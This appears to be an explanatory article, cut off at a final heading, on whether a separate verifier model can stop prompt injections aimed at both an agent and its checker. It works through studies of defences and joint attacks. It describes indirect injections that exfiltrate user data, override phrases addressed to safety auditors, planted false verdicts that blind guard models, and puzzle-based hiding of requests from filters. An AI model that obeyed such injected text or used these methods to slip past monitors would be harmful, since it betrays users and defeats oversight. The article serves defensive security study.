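# Can a separate verifier stop an injection attack aimed at both the generating model and its checker?

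## What a verifier is, and how one injection can reach both models

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text. The attacker places instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them instead of those from its user or developer. The term dates from 2022. That September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) shared examples from Riley Goodside in which a model told to translate a sentence into French instead obeyed a command inside the sentence.

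The weakness comes from the way a model receives its input. Developers join their own instructions and outside content into a single prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that they then treat the response as if a robust boundary separated the two. The model has no such boundary and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, whoever wrote it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write this computation as F(p || d), where p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data and || means that d follows p in one string.

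Suppose someone reading a web page asks a browser assistant to summarise it. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, for example by browsing or sending messages. The page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the user's email address and post it in the comments. This is an indirect prompt injection, meaning one that arrives through a web page, email, file or tool result. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reported a real attack of this kind in August 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, passed page text to its model without marking it off from the user's request. The user only had to click the summary button for instructions in a Reddit comment to make the assistant collect login details from the user's open accounts and post them where the attacker could read them.

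Such instructions are already on the open web, though most are fairly mild. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Some were meant to disrupt AI systems or manipulate reputations, and others to protect content or detect bots. In controlled tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. An attacker targeting a particular agent is likely to do better.

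### From the page to the action

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model receives the developer's and the user's instructions, may reason about them, and writes a tool call, which is a single action for the surrounding software to carry out. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, and the loop begins again. In the example, the agent's first tool call fetches the page. This puts the page text, including the hidden instructions, in the same context as the user's request. If the injection works, the next tool call posts the user's address in the comments.

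The model in this loop is the generator, which produces the answer or proposes the action. When it proposes the comment, the tool call is only text and has no effect outside the system until some software executes it, so a verifier can check it first. A verifier is any component that accepts or rejects the generator's input, its answer or its proposed action. It may be a model, a program or a person. The four kinds that matter here differ in what they look at and how they decide.

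An input detector examines the page itself for signs of injection. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to do this. The guard runs in parallel with the agent and reads the same screenshots and HTML. The agent's action goes ahead only if the guard approves it or a person overrides the guard.

An output judge reads the generator's answer before the user does. In the example, it would probably pass the summary, because the summary is decent and the harm is in the comment.

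An action checker assesses whether a proposed tool call fits what the user wanted. For example, it might flag a call that posts a comment when the user asked only for a summary of a page. In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools the next step will plausibly need. If the next call departs from that prediction, or if its arguments (the address, link or command it contains) can be traced to outside text, the system retrieves the passages that seem responsible. A verifier model then decides whether they contain an injection. If it finds one, the system masks the passages and the agent tries again.

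A code-enforced check applies a rule through ordinary software, with no language model making the decision. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, built one that blocks high-risk tools unless the platform has a record that the user confirmed the action, so text on a page claiming that the user confirmed it has no effect on the check.

Verifiers like this are in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that screens each tool call the company's coding agent makes.

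### What "independent" can mean

The usual argument for a verifier is that it is independent of the generator, so one attack is unlikely to defeat both. People use the word "verifier" for at least five different arrangements.

The weakest kind of verifier is a second call to the generator's own model, with a fresh prompt asking whether the action looks right. The second call does not include the first conversation, but it uses the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds to any text.

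A verifier can also have different weights from the generating model, though both may come from the same developer. Willison points out that the Claude Code classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even when the user's main session runs on another model. The two models are less alike when they come from different developers and are trained on different data. ActGuard's default verifier is OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the agents it protected in tests included models from Google and DeepSeek. It is unclear how much difference this makes, since all such models learn to follow instructions in text.

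A verifier can also work from different inputs than the generator. It may have less material, as with an isolated verifier, which does not see the untrusted content the generator has read. Or it may have more, such as a database the attacker cannot write to. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of inputs and weights in an experiment on agents that act on company data. Two different models checking against the same source approved 62.9% of unsafe proposals. When one of the two read an independent source instead, the pair approved 22.9%. Switching the source mattered far more than switching the model. The faults in that experiment were out-of-date records, not attacks, and the verifiers were small models, so the figures do not carry over to prompt injection, though the distinction between inputs and weights does.

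Finally, the verifier can be a different kind of mechanism, such as a program that compares a recipient with a list of permitted addresses. This program has no tendency to follow instructions. Jacob and colleagues apply a related idea to two models. The model that reads untrusted text may pass the other only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, because an integer cannot contain a command.

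A system can have some of these and lack others. Two models from different companies that both read the poisoned page differ in weights and training but not in inputs. If a system instead calls one model twice and leaves the page out of the second call, only the inputs differ.

### The chance that both fail

ActGuard's threat model states exactly what the attacker needs. At some step after the injection, the agent must propose an action that belongs to the set achieving the attacker's goal, and the system must execute it. A joint attack is one injection that brings about both: it makes the generator do what the attacker wants and also gets the result past the verifier. Its probability is

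P(joint success) = P(generator hijacked) × P(verifier passes the result, given the hijack)

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the two components are independent, as long as the second factor is the conditional probability. The left-hand side is the attack success rate of the whole system, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Suppose 20% of attacks hijack the generator, so 20% would succeed without a verifier. A verifier that misses 10% of those lets 2% of all attacks succeed, while one that misses 70% lets 14% succeed.

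Yin's experiments come close to measuring the two factors separately. They used 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 attack variants. With no defence, 33.3% of attacks succeeded. A keyword filter reduced this to 20.0%, a sandbox that restricts the arguments of tool calls to 6.7%, and the confirmation gate to zero. Throughout, the model proposed the dangerous tool in 49% to 50% of cases, though some proposals had empty arguments and would have done no damage. So these three defences did not change the first factor and reduced only the second. The filter let through about 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded with no defence, and the sandbox about 20%. A stricter system prompt also reduced the success rate to zero, but by changing the model's behaviour, and it also stopped all 20 harmless tasks.

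A cautious designer may assume the worst about the generator. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes in its threat model an agent that obeys every injection and tries every variant of every attack. This assumption sets the first factor to 1, so the defence depends entirely on the verifier.

The second factor is the verifier's miss rate among attacks that have already hijacked this generator. The number usually available is the verifier's false-negative rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through on some test set, and using that instead can give the wrong joint rate. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks hijack the generator, and an input detector misses 16 of the 100. Its false-negative rate is 16%, and multiplying that by the 20% hijack rate gives a joint success rate of 3.2%. But if 14 of the 16 missed attacks are among the 20 that hijack the generator, the joint rate is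 14%. With only the hijack rate and the false-negative rate, we can conclude only that the joint rate is between zero and 16%.

There are reasons to fear the upper end. An attack that has already worked on one language model may be more likely to work on another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two model judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions and both missed the same 5.2%, whereas independent errors would overlap on only 1.1%. The study tested two checkers rather than a generator and its checker, and no attacker was adapting to them. A real attacker can also choose which attack to send instead of drawing one at random from a test set.

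The overlap could also be smaller than chance would predict. A crude injection that orders the model to drop its task may hijack a weak generator but be the kind a detector recognises best. An action checker may spot a hijacked action, such as posting a comment in the middle of a summarisation task, more easily than the text that caused it. Whether the overlap is larger or smaller than chance would predict depends on the two models and the attack, so it has to be measured.

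### Three routes past the verifier

**Shared text.** The simplest way for an injection to reach both models is through a poisoned page that both read. The verifier may then follow the injected instructions too, or fail to recognise them as an attack. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a guard model is open to injection because it is also a model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many injections that beat detectors were neither obviously harmful nor clearly intended to override the user. WebAgentGuard is exposed to this route by design because it has to read the page to judge it. ActGuard's verifier is too, because it receives the suspect passages.

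**Relay.** A verifier that never sees the page may still read the generator's output, which an attacker partly controls after a hijack. The attacker's text can reach the verifier through the generator's explanation of its action or through an argument in the tool call. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for injections passed in messages between agents in a six-agent system. The recipients were agents with their own tasks, so the result shows that injections can spread this way but doesn't measure how often they would fool a checker. Withholding the generator's prose as well as the page, as Anthropic does for the Claude Code classifier, blocks the route through the explanation. The verifier still has to see the tool call, because that is what it checks.

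**Plausible action.** On this route, the attacker's text doesn't need to influence the verifier. In a variant of the earlier example, the user asks the assistant to find the organiser's address on an event page and send a registration form there, but the attacker has altered the address. The assistant proposes an email to the address on the page, as the user asked, and an uncorrupted verifier may approve it.

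Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that any defence is limited when an attack can be worded exactly like a legitimate request. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the claim is true, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false. A verifier that cannot tell which is the case will either pay refunds on false claims or refuse true ones. They also tested two detectors from Meta on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one version asserting an authority that the other did not. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was somewhat unfair because the detectors saw only the email and not what the user had authorised, but input detectors often have to work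 without that information.

Whether this is still prompt injection depends partly on the definition. Jacob and colleagues exclude merely false or misleading input from their threat model because it does not change the model's task. In a system that sends forms and pays refunds, such input does much the same damage as input that changes the task, so a deployer still has to account for it.

The five kinds of independence do very different things to these routes.

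| What differs from the generator | Shared text | Relay | Plausible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the call | Little protection | Little protection | Little protection |
| Weights | May lower the odds | May lower the odds | Helps only if the verifier judges better |
| Developer and training data | May lower the odds further | May lower the odds further | Helps only if the verifier judges better |
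| Inputs | Blocks it, if the verifier does not see the page | Blocks it only if no attacker text survives in the generator's output | Helps if the verifier has true information the attacker cannot alter |
| Mechanism | Code has no instructions to follow, but rewording can evade a text filter | Same as for shared text | Blocks it only where a rule forbids the action |

Only measurement can show how much changing the model helps. Withholding the page closes a channel completely, but a verifier that has not seen the event page cannot notice that the address on it looks wrong. Code can also miss attacks that take the plausible-action route. *APEX* (2026), a study of runtime defences for agents, notes that a bad value from an authorised source can reach a permitted action as a permitted argument, and so satisfy every written rule.

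Views differ on whether a language model should serve as the verifier. Supporters of designs like ActGuard hold that a separate checking model is worth having because it will catch some of the attacks that succeed against the generator. Willison argued the opposite in a September 2022 post titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI", on the grounds that a second language model has the same weakness as the first. Others accept a model as verifier if it is kept away from the attacker's text, as Google has done with the one in its Chrome browser. David C, along with Narisetty and colleagues, would put the decisive check in code, so that it doesn't depend on a language model that an injection could manipulate.

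## The case for adding a separate checking model

Supporters of a separate checking model can concede that the checker is also vulnerable to injection. They claim only that one text will seldom both hijack the generator and get the result approved. If they are right, the checker helps even when it reads the same poisoned page.

### One text, two goals

To hijack a generator, injected text usually has to work as a command, and a checker looks for commands in the middle of an email or web page. If an attacker softens the wording to get past the checker, the generator may no longer follow it.

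The largest test of this trade-off was a public contest, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), in which 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an AI email assistant send a message its user had not asked for. Participants knew which defences they faced. The organisers recorded whether the assistant called its sending tool, even when the defences flagged the email. In the first phase, it did so for 19% of the roughly 183,000 flagged emails but only 4% of the 180,000 unflagged ones. The gap probably overstates the trade-off, since many of the unflagged emails may have been probes or weak attempts that would have failed anyway.

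The best single detector in the contest was a language model prompted to flag injections. When the organisers later reran it on the 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, it caught 99.4%. Yet at one level, where the email also had to extract a confidential figure from GPT-4o-mini, 32% of the teams that tried eventually got past this judge, because they could keep trying without penalty. Across all levels, successful teams sent an average of 506 emails before their first success against the judge, compared with 89 against a text classifier. A judge like this is much more useful where somebody notices the first few hundred failures.

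### A narrower job

A generator has to carry out open-ended tasks, and it should follow some of the instructions it finds in outside text, such as the steps on a homework page. A verifier only has to answer one question and takes no actions.

General-purpose models work well as checkers against standard attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) put one in front of an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted injections. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to 0.5% with GPT-4o as the checker and to zero with GPT-4.1. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as checkers for web agents. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, classified between 90% and 96% of test pages correctly without special training.

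Splitting the job among more calls to the same model does not necessarily help. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) compared a single detector with a mock trial, in which one call argued that a text was an injection, another argued that it was harmless and a third gave the verdict. On 5,000 emails from the contest, the trial cut the share of attacks caught from 95.7% to 73.8% with Gemma 3 12B and from 59.8% to 14.9% with Llama 3.3 8B, and raised it only from 17.4% to 25.6% with Phi-4-mini. On a separate set of prompts, the trial raised fewer false alarms with all three models. The calls were independent only in the weakest sense, since they used the same model, and the argument that a text was harmless seems mainly to have made the third call less likely to flag it.

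### How ActGuard audits an action

ActGuard, the action checker from Wang and colleagues, narrows the job further by selecting what the verifier has to judge. It works as follows.

1. Each time the agent proposes an action, it also names one to three tools it may plausibly need next. This forecast is only a reference, and an action outside it can still go ahead.
2. The system cuts earlier tool results into chunks of 80 to 180 characters and merges near-duplicates.
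3. If the next action uses a tool outside the forecast, the system retrieves the five chunks most similar to the action and scores how far each one pushed the agent towards that tool. If the tool was in the forecast, the system retrieves the five chunks most similar to the action's arguments, because an attacker may have changed an address or link and left the tool alone.
4. The verifier receives the user's request, the full record of tool results, the proposed action and the suspect chunks, each with its neighbours.
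5. The verifier decides whether any of these chunks contains an injection. It returns a yes or no, the identifiers of the offending chunks and a one-sentence reason. It may not mark anything outside the list.
6. The system replaces the marked chunks with a placeholder, the agent proposes a new action, and the audit starts again.

The score in the third step is

score(s) = [log P(f) − log P(f without s)] / |f| − [log P(g) − log P(g without s)] / |g|

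Here f is the tool the agent proposed, g is the most likely tool in the forecast, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of their names in tokens. The probabilities come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, run on the history with and without chunk s. Suppose a browser assistant proposes posting a comment when the forecast was to fetch another page. If masking a chunk lowers the log-probability of commenting by 2 per token and raises the log-probability of fetching by 1 per token, the chunk scores 3. Every chunk with a positive score goes to the verifier.

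The verifier's prompt defines injections as attempts to override instructions, unrelated extra tasks, disclosure of private data and false claims of authority. It exempts ordinary workflow steps and payment details on a bill the user asked to pay. Exempting payment details keeps the agent useful, but a forged account number on a convincing bill would probably pass the check, so ActGuard leaves the plausible-action route largely open.

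The main test of ActGuard used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in which some third-party instructions are legitimate. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-5-mini as the verifier, ActGuard cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks under attack, 47.5%, up from 35.4%. Much of the drop in successful attacks depended on finding the right evidence. Without the search based on arguments, the attack success rate on one of the benchmark's three suites was 24.5% instead of 3.0%.

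A second call to the same model can give a good deal of protection against attacks that don't target the verifier. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and verifier, the attack success rate was 1.6%, the lowest among the four verifiers compared. So the model, which fell for half the attacks as an agent, recognised nearly all of them as a verifier. It also raised false alarms, and the agent completed only 24.0% of its tasks under attack. Because the weights were the same and the verifier could read the attacker's text, the gain must have come from the separate call, the narrower question and the pre-selected evidence.

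### When the injection also addresses the verifier

Wang and colleagues then tested attacks that also targeted the verifier. They added an instruction, just before the attacker's goal, for any safety auditor to disregard its rules and report no injection. They ran this on AgentDyn with three verifiers, one from the same developer as the GPT-4o-mini agent and two from other developers. Each cell gives the percentage without the added instruction, then with it. Accuracy and recall are for the verifier's decisions on individual chunks, and recall is the share of injected chunks that it marked.

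| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.14 → 97.64 | 90.43 → 92.53 | 2.14 → 1.55 | 47.50 → 48.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.95 → 98.97 | 91.84 → 92.04 | 2.32 → 2.32 | 42.68 → 43.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.23 → 98.95 | 92.63 → 93.33 | 2.50, no clear rise | 39.46 → 41.07 |

The added instruction fooled none of the verifiers. Recall rose slightly, perhaps because text addressed to an auditor is itself suspicious. Wang and colleagues credit the prompt's layout, which puts the attacker's text in a field of material to audit and keeps the rules outside it. But this separation exists only in the prompt, and nothing forces a model to respect it. The instruction was also a single fixed template that nobody had optimised against the verifiers. The test didn't include GPT-4o-mini as a verifier, so it doesn't cover an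 agent and a checker with the same weights.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports similar resistance in a verifier that checks an airline agent's actions against company policy. On 24 tasks with GPT-5.4, a note planted in the tool results falsely claimed prior approval. One version of the verifier passed two forbidden actions, but the note did not directly cause either mistake. The paper describes the resistance as "empirical and specific to this payload" because the verifier's prompt ranks tool results above the user's claims but doesn't separate data fields from free text within those results.

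Other guards did much worse when an attack targeted them. Cao and colleagues planted false verdicts written in the guard's own output format. When these were in the HTML of their test pages, recall for the larger version of WebAgentGuard fell from 85.2% to 22.9%. Their own guard, WARD, was also vulnerable until they trained it on 10,500 examples of attacks aimed at guards, mixed with as many harmless pages. Recall for the larger WARD model fell as low as 17.3% on one benchmark without that training, but was 100% on all five benchmarks with it, against planted texts that were not in the training data.

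These guards had different weights from the agents they protected but read the same pages, and different weights alone did not keep the injections from working on them. A model can evidently learn to treat a message addressed to it as a sign of an attack, but a designer can't assume that a model without that training will do so.

### Running the judge again with a false answer

Instead of seeking a second opinion, a system can run the same judge twice and change one of its inputs. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, developed this for judges that mark answers to questions. They define a blind attack as a submission for which the judge's verdict does not depend on the true answer:

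verdict(q, â, a) ⊥ a | q, â

where q is the question, â the submission and a the true answer. The judge first compares the submission with the true answer. If it accepts, the system runs it again with a deliberately false answer, such as "Penguin" where the question asks for the name of a band. An honest answer passes the first run and fails the second. If a submission passes both, the judge would probably have accepted it whatever the true answer was, and the system reports an attack.

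Liu and colleagues tested seven judge models on 600 questions, 100 from each of six datasets, including GSM8K and TriviaQA. Early trials had suggested that modern models resist direct injections fairly well, so they used a subtler attack that submitted a reworded version of the question in place of an answer. With the first run alone, o1 accepted 599 of the 600 attacks and GPT-4o accepted 575. With the second run added, o1 accepted one and GPT-4o accepted two. The F1 score for attack detection, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.998 for o1 and 0.958 for GPT-4o. The second run helped weaker models less. GPT-3.5-turbo still accepted 127 attacks, down from 371, and its F1 score was 0.564.

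The set-up favours the method, though. Both prompts instruct the judge to accept input that "aligns with the question", and the second adds that a paraphrase counts. A strong model that accepts a reworded question twice is following its instructions, so the high scores are weak evidence about injections that work in some other way.

In this design the weights stay the same, and the independence comes from one input, the false answer, which the attacker cannot see. The method is hard to apply to agents, because a proposed action has no known right answer to replace. A designer could rerun an action checker with an unrelated user request and see whether it still approves, but many harmless actions would pass both times. An injection could also be written to sway the judge only when the reference answer looks plausible. The second run might miss such an attack, which is not blind because its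 effect depends on the reference.

### Detectors that work differently

A verifier can also work without reading text as a language model does. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the generator's attention values, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. For a tool result, the classifier uses how strongly its tokens attend to the user's request, because this attention tends to be weaker when the text contains a conflicting instruction. It sorts the text into instructions that conflict with the request, instructions that fit it, and plain information. The classifier is independent of the generator only in its mechanism, because its signal comes from the generator's own weights and the same input.

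The adaptive test used a gradient-guided search to find changes to the injected text that would both make the generator give the attacker's answer and lower the classifier's confidence that the text was an injection. The search ran for 50 steps per sample on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark built from seven language tasks. The attack success rates below are for the generator with no defence.

| Generator | False-negative rate, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
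|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0% → 5% | 48% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 8% | 41% → 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 5% | 49% → 19% |

The altered texts escaped the classifier a little more often and hijacked the generator much less often, as the two-goals argument predicts. The results do not include how many texts did both. For Qwen3, that share must be between zero and 5%, and it would be 1% if the two outcomes were independent.

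This is encouraging, but the attack was probably weak. Fifty steps is a short search, and a longer one might recover some of the lost success. The printed formula for the search also appears to have a sign error, since minimising it would make the classifier more confident that it had found an injection. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the search was making the attack easier to detect.

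In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) makes the general case for combining different kinds of detectors. A stronger version of one detector still relies on one property of the text, and an attacker who knows that property can change it. If the detectors rely on unrelated properties, the attacker has to change all of them at once, which Munirathinam considers strictly harder. It may not be, because a single rewording might defeat two very different detectors.

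Munirathinam's own evidence is small. One detector, which matches word sequences against known attacks, caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none once the attacker chose synonyms missing from its lists. Another, which looks for changes in writing style, caught all 20, but none when the attacker kept the text below its minimum length. The full set of 34 detectors caught all 20 of those short attacks, and 14 with its trained language classifier switched off. However, that classifier caught all 20 by itself, so a single better detector would have done as well as the full set. The attack also targeted only the style detector, not the whole set.

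The email contest allows a better comparison. One of its detectors, TaskTracker, checks for shifts in a model's internal activations after it reads outside text. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the first-phase attacks against versions of TaskTracker built on two Microsoft models, Phi-3 and Phi-4. The Phi-4 version caught 88.1% of the attacks. Pairing it with the Phi-3 version, which caught 76.1% alone, raised the total to 92.7%. Pairing it instead with a text classifier that caught only 60.4% alone raised the total to 92.4%. The much weaker detector of a different kind added almost as much as the stronger one of the same kind. Participants had written their emails against only some of these detectors, which may have affected how much the detected attacks overlapped.

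In the contest's second phase, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined. The organisers had also strengthened several defences and added new ones, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the mix of mechanisms.

### Known attacks and adaptive ones

The case for adding a checking model is strong for known attacks. A checker can stop most of them even when it reads the attacker's text, and in ActGuard's main test it did so even though it had the same weights as the agent. The evidence is much weaker for an attacker who optimises one text against both an agent and a language-model verifier. ActGuard's test used a fixed template, the counterfactual evaluation test used only reworded questions, and AlignSentinel's verifier was a classifier that cannot follow instructions. The contest came closest to testing such an attacker, and persistent people often beat the judge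 in it.

A defence can perform much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *PromptArmor* reported an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo's fixed attacks with its best guard model. When Cao and colleagues tested the same defence against adaptive attacks on a different set of tasks, 92% succeeded, compared with about 3% against their own trained guard.

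## The case that a second language model has the same weakness

PromptArmor's failure against adaptive attacks would not surprise critics of model-based checking. They argue, in four steps, that a second language model is open to injection for the same reason as the first.

1. A language model receives its developer's instructions and outside content as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.
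2. A language model acting as a verifier also receives one stream, which joins its checking rules to the material it has to check.
3. Whatever makes the generator open to injection therefore makes the verifier open to it too.
4. An attacker who can defeat the generator can therefore defeat both models with one text.

For ordinary language models, the first three steps are hard to dispute. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. A verifier is also a deputy, because its approval lets the action proceed. But a joint attack depends on the fourth step, which doesn't follow from the other three.

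### Willison's two posts

The view goes back to two posts that Willison published on consecutive days in September 2022. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) worried that no number of automated tests could prove that nobody would ever find a wording that got through. Upgrading to a new model would also mean starting again, because it might interpret the same prompt differently.

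The next day's post, *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), discussed proposed fixes, including a model that classifies incoming text and a model that classifies the generator's output. Willison's favourite counterexample, from Marco Bueno, was a short input with one message for the generator and another for the detector. This input has the structure of a joint attack, though the post reports no test of it.

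Willison's main objection was that a checking model can't guarantee protection. He thought a defence that works 99% of the time was no good, because attackers will find the remaining 1%. By contrast, developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database query, by keeping user input separate from the query. If they make a mistake, they know how to fix it.

If a verifier passes 1% of the attempts that hijack the generator, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes n such attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, but not every attacker can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, and suggests that defenders watch for failed tool calls to catch them early.

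The post is less absolute than its title. Willison allowed that a 95% effective defence might be good enough for some applications, and that a user whose own malicious input produces a strange answer in private does little harm. He would trust only an enforced separation between instructions and untrusted input. In August 2024 he added that system prompts, a separate field for the developer's instructions, had not proved fully reliable. His view is consistent with the results for ActGuard, which made attacks succeed much less often but did not guarantee protection.

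Researchers have since built working attacks on pairs of models. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make a generator pass an attack to its guard model. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), written for the security company HiddenLayer, found that one input could defeat both a generator and its language-model judge in OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of safety checks for developers.

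### The same weakness, but which text?

Let H be the set of texts that hijack a particular generator, and V the set of texts that get the result past a particular verifier. The shared weakness makes it likely that both sets have members. A joint attack needs a text that belongs to both, and

H ≠ ∅ and V ≠ ∅ do not imply H ∩ V ≠ ∅

In the browser example, the hidden text tells the assistant to post the user's email address in the comments. Suppose the verifier reads the same page and is just as inclined to obey. It has no tool for posting comments and can only accept or reject the assistant's action, and the hidden text doesn't tell it to accept. The attacker needs the verifier to accept, and text that works on the generator may not make it do so.

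The attacker can try to solve this by putting two messages in one text, one for each model, as Bueno did. But each model reads both messages, and the one meant for the verifier can reveal the attack, so a weakness in each model may not be enough for a joint attack. Tests of guards gave mixed results on this. ActGuard's verifiers became slightly better at spotting injections when the text also addressed the verifiers, while WebAgentGuard missed most injections that came with planted verdicts.

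Mangaokar and colleagues also tested attacks that did not target the guard. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get forbidden answers, and two guard models that judged the generator's response. Some attacks added a string that a computer search had optimised against a model, and others reworded the request to be persuasive. The table gives the results for each guard. The last column is the share of otherwise successful attacks that each guard missed, calculated from their figures.

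| Generator | Attack | Success with no guard | Success with a guard | Share missed by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | Optimised string | 90% | 16%, 14% | 18%, 16% |
| Guanaco 13B | Optimised string | 88% | 21%, 14% | 24%, 16% |
| Vicuna 33B | Persuasive wording | 88% | 64%, 52% | 73%, 59% |
| Guanaco 13B | Persuasive wording | 84% | 50%, 33% | 60%, 39% |
| Llama 2 70B | Persuasive wording | 66% | 56%, 44% | 85%, 67% |

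One of the guards was Vicuna 33B itself. When it was the generator, 90% of the optimised strings worked against it, but as the guard it still caught most of the resulting answers, even though generator and guard presumably shared every weakness. This is probably because the guard received only the response, which didn't contain the string. The guards missed far more of the attacks that used persuasive wording, which may be because such wording seems to affect the response as well. These are old models judging harmful content, so the percentages are a poor guide to current verifiers. They do show that the same weights can fail on very different texts when the generator and guard have different inputs and jobs.

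HiddenLayer's results also fit this reading. The judge flagged both original attacks with 95% confidence, and McCauley and Schulz had to adapt each one to get it past. They argue that if the base model is vulnerable to injection, the judge will be too. Their demonstration supports this claim, which is the third step of the critics' argument. In their conclusion, however, they call for "independent validation layers" and treat model-based judges as a supplement to other defences. They don't specify whether a language model from another developer would count as independent.

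The argument that a second language model shares the first's weakness considers only its susceptibility to injected instructions, but the ability to follow instructions can also help a verifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) used a small text classifier to check claims against retrieved passages, some of which an attacker had contaminated. It suggests that a large language model in the same role might be more robust, because it can reason across passages, but also more susceptible to instructions hidden in them. It tested neither effect.

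How much H and V overlap for real models is therefore an empirical question. Yang measured the overlap for two judges and found that they shared about half their misses. Two theoretical papers try to establish limits without measurement, by proving that some failures are unavoidable no matter how well the checker is trained.

### A theorem about filters faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no input filter can detect every adversarial prompt if it runs much faster than the model. In the proof, an attacker hides a message that takes so much computation to read that the model has time to read it but the filter doesn't.

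The hiding place is a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that dates from 1996. Its maker picks two large prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

which is what remains after squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder on division by n each time. Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3 and q = 11, for example, n is 33. For r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and 2⁴ is 16. Someone without the factors has to square ten times to reach the same 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are far too large for anyone to recover from n.

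The theorem assumes that no other shortcut exists, even with many processors, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have long relied on similar assumptions.

Let M be a model that takes time of order t per token, and let G be a source of innocent prompts with enough variety to hide a puzzle in. The theorem holds for any such M and G and for a sparse set of harmful requests. It states that for some ε between 0 and 1 there are an adversarial prompt source G′ and a modified model M′ for which three things are true:

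- When G′ disguises a harmful request, M′ responds to the disguised prompt almost exactly as M would respond to the request itself.
- M′ responds to nearly all prompts from G exactly as M does.
- No filter that runs in time o(t^ε), meaning time that grows more slowly than t^ε, can distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones with more than a small advantage over guessing. This advantage shrinks as the primes get larger.

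To disguise a request, G′ encrypts it with the puzzle's solution as the key. It then processes the puzzle and the encrypted request so that together they look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose its words, and G′ uses these bits to write an ordinary-looking prompt. M′ recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Suppose the next token has a one-in-four chance of being a 1. Two random bits can decide this, with 00 giving a 1 and the other three patterns giving a 0. A 0 alone doesn't reveal which of the three patterns produced it, so the method carries the remaining randomness, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, into the choice of the following token. The full sequence can then reveal every bit.

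Making the filter stricter would not help, because it cannot distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones and would have to reject both equally often. The theorem covers harmful requests from users, but the same reasoning should apply to an injected web page, because a page can also be worded in many ways.

### Which verifiers the theorem covers

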